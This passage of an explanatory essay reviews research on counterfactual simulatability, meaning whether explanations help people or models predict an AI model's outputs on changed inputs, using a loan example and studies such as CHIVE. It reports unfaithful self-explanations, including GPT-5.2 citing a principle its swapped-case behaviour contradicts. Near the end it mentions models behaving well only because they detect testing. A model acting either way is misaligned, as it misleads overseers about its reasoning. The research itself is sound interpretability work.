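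| Röber and colleagues | Why, or how to be that | Scores, or feature values | Only the counterfactuals contain new values |

Even the studies that kept to one format did not isolate the effect of the question. The sentence about John contains one number in the causal version and two in the counterfactual version, and the extra number might explain the small advantage in accuracy. In the smart office, one causal explanation was that a door was locked because it was before 8:30, and the counterfactual was that it would be open if it were not before 8:30, which differs almost only in wording. In another scene, the causal explanation for dim lighting was that only one person was in the room, while the counterfactual was that connecting a device to the projector would have made it brighter. These explanations give different facts, so a preference for one could be for its fact rather than for the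 kind of explanation.

### A design that would separate them

A factorial experiment would give separate answers about the question and the format, because it combines every question with every format and assigns people at random to the combinations. Suppose a lender tests two questions and two formats, and applicants get these invented scores on a test of how well they understood the decision.

| | Sentence | Chart |
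|---|---|---|
| Why was I refused? | 60 | 70 |
| What would get me the loan? | 70 | 80 |

Counterfactuals add ten points in either format, and charts add ten points for either question. A study that compared only the why chart with the counterfactual sentence would find 70 in both groups and wrongly conclude that counterfactuals make no difference. With all four groups, the researchers can also calculate the interaction, which is the benefit of the counterfactual in a chart minus its benefit in a sentence. Here it is 10 − 10 = 0. A large interaction would mean that question and format have to be chosen together. Estimating an interaction takes about four times as many participants as estimating a main effect of the same size.

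The content of the answers also has to match as closely as the questions allow. The lender could answer the first question with "We refused you because you missed two payments, and with your income and time in the job we accept at most one". It could answer the second with "We would have approved you with one missed payment instead of two". Both answers give the actual number of missed payments and the number that would have been accepted, so any advantage of the second answer could not be due to an extra number.

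The test must not favour one question either. People who have read the counterfactual have an advantage if the test asks which change would earn approval, as do people who have read the reason if it asks which fact counted against them. The experiment should include both tasks and report their results separately, along with satisfaction ratings.

Two studies come close to the full design. VanNostrand and colleagues crossed two types of counterfactual with three presentations, but both types answer the how-to-be-that question. Röber and colleagues randomly assigned people both a type of explanation and one of three ways of viewing it. But they used the viewing mode only as a control variable in their main analyses, and the importance scores and counterfactuals differed in content as well as in the question they answered.

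## Predicting what-if answers as a test of any explanation

A fair comparison of explanations needs a test that people can take after reading any of them. One possible test is to describe a changed input and ask what the model would output. Everyone gets the same forward what-if questions, whether they saw a chart, a rule, a list of scores or a sentence, and the right answers are the model's actual outputs. Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on changed inputs.

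*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply the test to free-text explanations from language models. In its example, a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

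Chen and colleagues measure two things. Let C* be the set of changed inputs for which the explanation seems to the reader to settle the answer. Let h(x′) be the reader's prediction, f(x′) the model's output, and α a measure of similarity between two inputs. Then

precision = (1/|C*|) · sum over x′ in C* of 1[h(x′) = f(x′)]

generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs in C*

Precision is the share of these predictions that are right. Generality is high when the explanation covers inputs that differ a lot from each other.

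The loan model shows how the two can come apart. Suppose a reader has to predict the lender's decision on six changed versions of the refused application:

| Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 euros | 1 | Approved |
| 40,000 euros | −1 | Refused |
| One missed payment | 0 | Approved |
| Four years in the job | −1 | Refused |
| 20,000 euros and one missed payment | −2 | Refused |
| 40,000 euros and four years in the job | 1 | Approved |

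When nothing settles the answer, the reader guesses that the lender would refuse again.

| What the reader sees | Cases it seems to settle | Precision | Right out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | None | – | 3 |
| "We refused you because you missed two payments." | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| "We would have approved you with one missed payment." | 1 | 100% | 4 |
| "With your time in the job and payment record, we approve incomes of at least 45,000 euros." | 2 | 100% | 4 |
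| The lender's formula | 6 | 100% | 6 |

The reader of the first explanation assumes that missed payments alone decide the outcome, and so gets three cases wrong. If similarity is the share of features with the same value, the first explanation and the formula both have a generality of 0.64, but only the formula is precise. The income threshold has a generality of 0.33. The single counterfactual has none, because it lets the reader predict only one case and there is no pair to compare.

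### The first results

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, and on choosing which of two replies people would prefer. Language models wrote up to ten changed inputs for each explanation. For the yes-or-no questions, three people judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each changed question. They could use common knowledge, such as the fact that pigs are omnivores, so "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can.

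Precision averaged about 80% on the yes-or-no questions and 89% on the preferences, where GPT-4 replaced the human readers. GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's, but some failed. For example, GPT-4 answered that bacon sandwiches were hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012), so training a model to give explanations that people like may not make it more predictable.

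Open-ended answers are harder to score, because nobody could predict the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each explanation into small units of information. Precision is the share of these units that appear in the model's new output. If the explanation is that a summary should include the key event and a quotation, and the summary of another article includes only the event, precision is one half.

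In a human evaluation of GPT-4 Turbo by Limpijankit and colleagues, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. They suggest that models describe skills better than they describe how they use knowledge. But the comparison is shaky, partly because the news prompt required abstract explanations, and "include the key event" fits almost any summary of almost any article. Also, the language model that split up the explanations did so correctly only 57% of the time in the medical task, compared with 96% for news.

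### Accuracy with and without the explanation

Precision gives an explanation credit for predictions that the reader could have made anyway. Later studies therefore test readers in two phases, without the explanation and then with it:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

In the loan example, the formula improves predictions of what-if answers by 50 percentage points, the counterfactual and the income threshold each improve them by 17, and "because you missed two payments" does not improve them.

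Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) used this design with both people and language models as readers. The 28 human participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. An explanation that raises confidence this much with so little gain in accuracy could easily do more harm than good.

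The gains were much larger when language models did the predicting, at about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The model readers could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. On one type of question, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, which is worse than chance. The model reader agreed with the human participants on only about 60% of their yes-or-no predictions, so its gains are a poor estimate of what people would gain.

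A fixed gain is harder to achieve when readers already predict well. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

For the loan, this is 1 for the formula and 1/3 for the counterfactual.

They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, mostly on tasks much like the loan, such as predicting heart disease from a short description of a patient. Five other language models then predicted the tested models' answers to changed inputs, which were 7,000 real cases that differed from the original in at most two features. Seeing the tested models' explanations of their own answers raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain. So a model can give useful reasons for its prediction even if it is poor at naming the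 smallest change that would alter it.

But depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

### One test for several formats

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) is the most direct comparison of formats. In it, three small language models, versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The questions formed 1,204 pairs, each about a single passage. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, saw a small model's answer to the first question in a pair and predicted the same model's answer to the second, with or without an explanation of the first answer.

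The models wrote some of the explanations themselves, either as a reasoning trace before the answer or as a justification after it. For the others, an attribution method found the sentence or token (a word or part of one) that most influenced the answer, and a template turned the result into text, such as "the model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

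| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence and its top token | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Hong and Roth conclude that format and granularity affect how well an explanation supports prediction, but the explanations they compared also differed in content. For a question about who patented an engine, the token explanation was just the word "Arthur", while the sentence explanation gave the inventor's name, the engine and two dates. So we can't tell from their results how a sentence would compare with a token if both gave the same information.

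Much of the gain may come from the passage itself. The prompt that Hong and Roth print for GPT-5-mini contains the two questions and the first answer, but not the passage. An explanation that quotes or describes the passage therefore supplies facts needed to answer the second question, whichever model it explains. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy for Llama by 4.5 points. The influential sentence raised it much more, so the attribution method was finding something useful, though that sentence could help with answering the question and not just with predicting Llama.

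Hong and Roth also gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning trace and asked it to predict another model's answers. A model's own trace always gave the largest gain, but a different model's trace gave 79% to 98% as much. This suggests that the traces mainly conveyed information about the passage and how to answer questions on it.

The ranking of explanations below reasoning traces also depends on which model makes the predictions. When DeepSeek-R1 read the explanations for Llama, traces still gained 17.9 points, but the influential sentence gained only 3.9. Adding the top token to the sentence made no real difference to DeepSeek-R1, whereas it had nearly halved the gain for GPT-5-mini. Both models read the same sentence, so a difference of that size reflects GPT-5-mini as much as the explanation.

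### Readers who ignore the explanation

Subtracting readers' accuracy without an explanation from their accuracy with one removes the effect of what they already knew, but it does not ensure that they use the explanation. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that people may predict a model's behavior from their knowledge of the world.

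Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found the same problem with language models as readers. They used text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a short biography, and selected equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. A reader who always gave the correct answer would match the classifier half the time. On several datasets, language models that knew only the task and the class names, and had seen none of the classifier's predictions, matched it more than 70% of the time, which means they made many of the same mistakes.

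Attributions, written reasons and explanations based on concepts all added little to this. The explanations may have been poor, or the readers may have found it easier to classify the text themselves. The gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where classifying the text directly is harder.

One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the reader has to learn from the explanation. Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing which class each label stands for. Their dummy explanation, which did only this, beat every real concept-based method. They recommend including such a dummy in every test of this kind, along with more cases that the classifier got wrong and more than one language model as the reader.

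A stricter test compares a model's own explanation with a different model's explanation of the same answer. Mayne and colleagues did this and found that the model's own explanation was more helpful to readers predicting its what-if answers, even when the other model was stronger. This is better evidence that an explanation is about a particular model than showing that it helps more than no explanation.

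### Finding the right answers by editing prompts

With the loan model, it is obvious which inputs one could change. A long conversation with a chatbot has no such list. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, published in August 2026, built a system called CHIVE that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and experiments on the prompts to learn what causes it. It works in four steps:

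1. Run a language model on thousands of real prompts, 30 times each.
2. Have a second model pick out unexpected behaviour and write a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, rerun the first model and count how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have another model judge whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma 3 had to explain code that included a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. After the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, only one response contained the error. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

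Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they drop everything in between. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are also plausible, because the agent chose to test those edits. The correct answers come from the measured changes and not from the agent's explanation, which may be partly wrong.

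### Three tools that did not help

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features, each with a short label.

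A strong language model read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the conversation alone or after using one tool up to five times. The scores below cover 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the strong model rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
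|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809–0.812 across the three tools | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools did better than reading the conversation, and Gemini did worse with two of them. The result was the same with a second target model, with more tool uses, and on the unfiltered claims.

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. In one conversation, Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc", whom the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The predictor was right about the effect of changing that default when it worked without the natural-language autoencoder, but after seeing the autoencoder's phrases about famous streamers, it wrongly predicted that the change would make no difference.

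The outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but not how that part affected the behaviour. For the natural-language autoencoder, only three of 479 true claims came with an explicit statement that one caused the other. These tools are not the kind of attribution that the impossibility theorems cover, but they leave a similar gap, because knowing that a model represents something is not enough to predict what would happen if that thing changed.

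Defenders of such tools say they are mainly useful for suggesting causes that researchers can then test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published successes of the natural-language autoencoder. Given only a description of the behaviour, two older Claude models named the cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time.

### Training a model to predict itself

The same claims can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained a small and a large Qwen model on about 37,000 and 40,000 claims, respectively, about their own behaviour. Both became much better at predicting the effect of new edits and came close to Claude Opus 4.8.

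The improvement extended to a task that was not in the training data. Users described a dispute and added their own view of who was at fault, and the model had to say whether its verdict would change without that view. Before training, the small model answered yes every time. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where its verdict would change and in 9% of the others. The large model answered yes in only 11% of the cases where its verdict would change and in none of the others.

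This does not mean that the models had learned to introspect. When the researchers trained the small Qwen model and a Llama model on the same claims about Llama, both predicted Llama's behaviour equally well. The same was true for Qwen's behaviour when both were trained on claims about Qwen. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, had interpreted the advantage of a model's own explanations as a sign of self-knowledge. The two studies used very different tasks, which may explain the disagreement.

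The models were also trained to write explanations, not just to answer yes or no. These explanations helped weak readers predict the effect of an edit but made strong readers worse at it, because the explanations contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often false.

### What a shared test means for the dispute

In these studies, "counterfactual" describes a type of question. The researchers asked people and models what-if questions after they had read reasoning traces, quoted sentences, tokens and activation descriptions, none of which had to contain a changed input. In the loan example, the formula scores best, although it doesn't mention any other applicant. An explanation can therefore help a reader answer counterfactual questions without being a counterfactual explanation.

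This does not mean that every explanation is a counterfactual one. Nor is passing the test enough to make something an explanation of the model. A list of the lender's last thousand decisions would help a reader predict the next one, but it gives no reason for this refusal. In the June study, most of the gain from a reasoning trace remained when the trace came from the wrong model.

Failing the test does not disqualify an explanation either. "We refused you because you missed two payments" did not improve predictions on the six cases, yet the missed payments were a real cause of the refusal. The explanation is shallow by Woodward's standard, and the test measures that well. But if the applicant wants the lender to justify counting missed payments at all, the right answer might not help with any of the six predictions.

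The test also covers only forward questions. The counterfactual about missed payments and the income threshold each gain 17 points, although only the threshold is useful as advice. To test how-to-be-that questions, researchers would have to ask readers which change they would make, then check whether it works and whether they could make it.

### Which changes to ask about

The choice of which inputs to change can reverse the ranking of explanations. Suppose four questions change only income, to 35,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 euros. A reader who always predicts refusal gets two right. Knowing the income threshold raises the score to four, while the counterfactual about missed payments leaves it at two. Now suppose the questions change only the number of missed payments, to zero, one, three and four. The counterfactual then raises the score from two to four, assuming the reader realises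 that fewer missed payments can only help. The income threshold leaves it at two.

Real studies show the same sensitivity. In Hong and Roth's January study, the human gain ranged from −2 to +6 points depending on how the researchers wrote the follow-up questions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on which inputs the language models happened to generate. The models wrote the inputs to suit each explanation, so two explanations of the same answer could also be tested on different questions.

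Mayne and colleagues describe some poor ways to choose what-if inputs. Changing one feature at a time misses how features work together. Inserting random words produces inputs that nobody would send. Inputs that differ too much from the original test the reader's knowledge of the world rather than the explanation. Their solution is to use real cases that differ in one or two features. This avoids most of these problems but needs a dataset with clear features, which an ordinary conversation lacks.

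None of these choices is neutral, so a score can only be interpreted alongside the questions used to produce it. When researchers compare formats, they should at least use the same questions for every explanation and choose them before seeing any of the explanations. A lender could base the questions on the changes that refused applicants report when they reapply.

### Why not just run the model?

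Anyone who can run the model on the changed input does not need to predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues concede this about their own test, and they had to bar the predictors from editing prompts or activations because that would have amounted to doing the experiment. As a result, nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach without running anything.

The objection is weaker for the refused applicant, who usually can't run the lender's model. Even a researcher with full access has to decide which changes to try, and a good explanation narrows the choice. One CHIVE investigation costs about one to two dollars in fees for the model that conducts it, which is cheap for one puzzle but expensive for thousands of conversations.

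Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a stand-in for harder cases. For example, developers want to know whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so, and there may be no clean edit to the prompt that would settle this. If a tool can't identify causes that a simple edit reveals, there is little reason to trust it in these harder cases. Success on the test is weaker evidence about them. CHIVE keeps behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of responses, and the main results use only claims with a concrete cause that a single edit can isolate. A tool could do well on those claims and still miss a cause that no edit to the prompt would expose.
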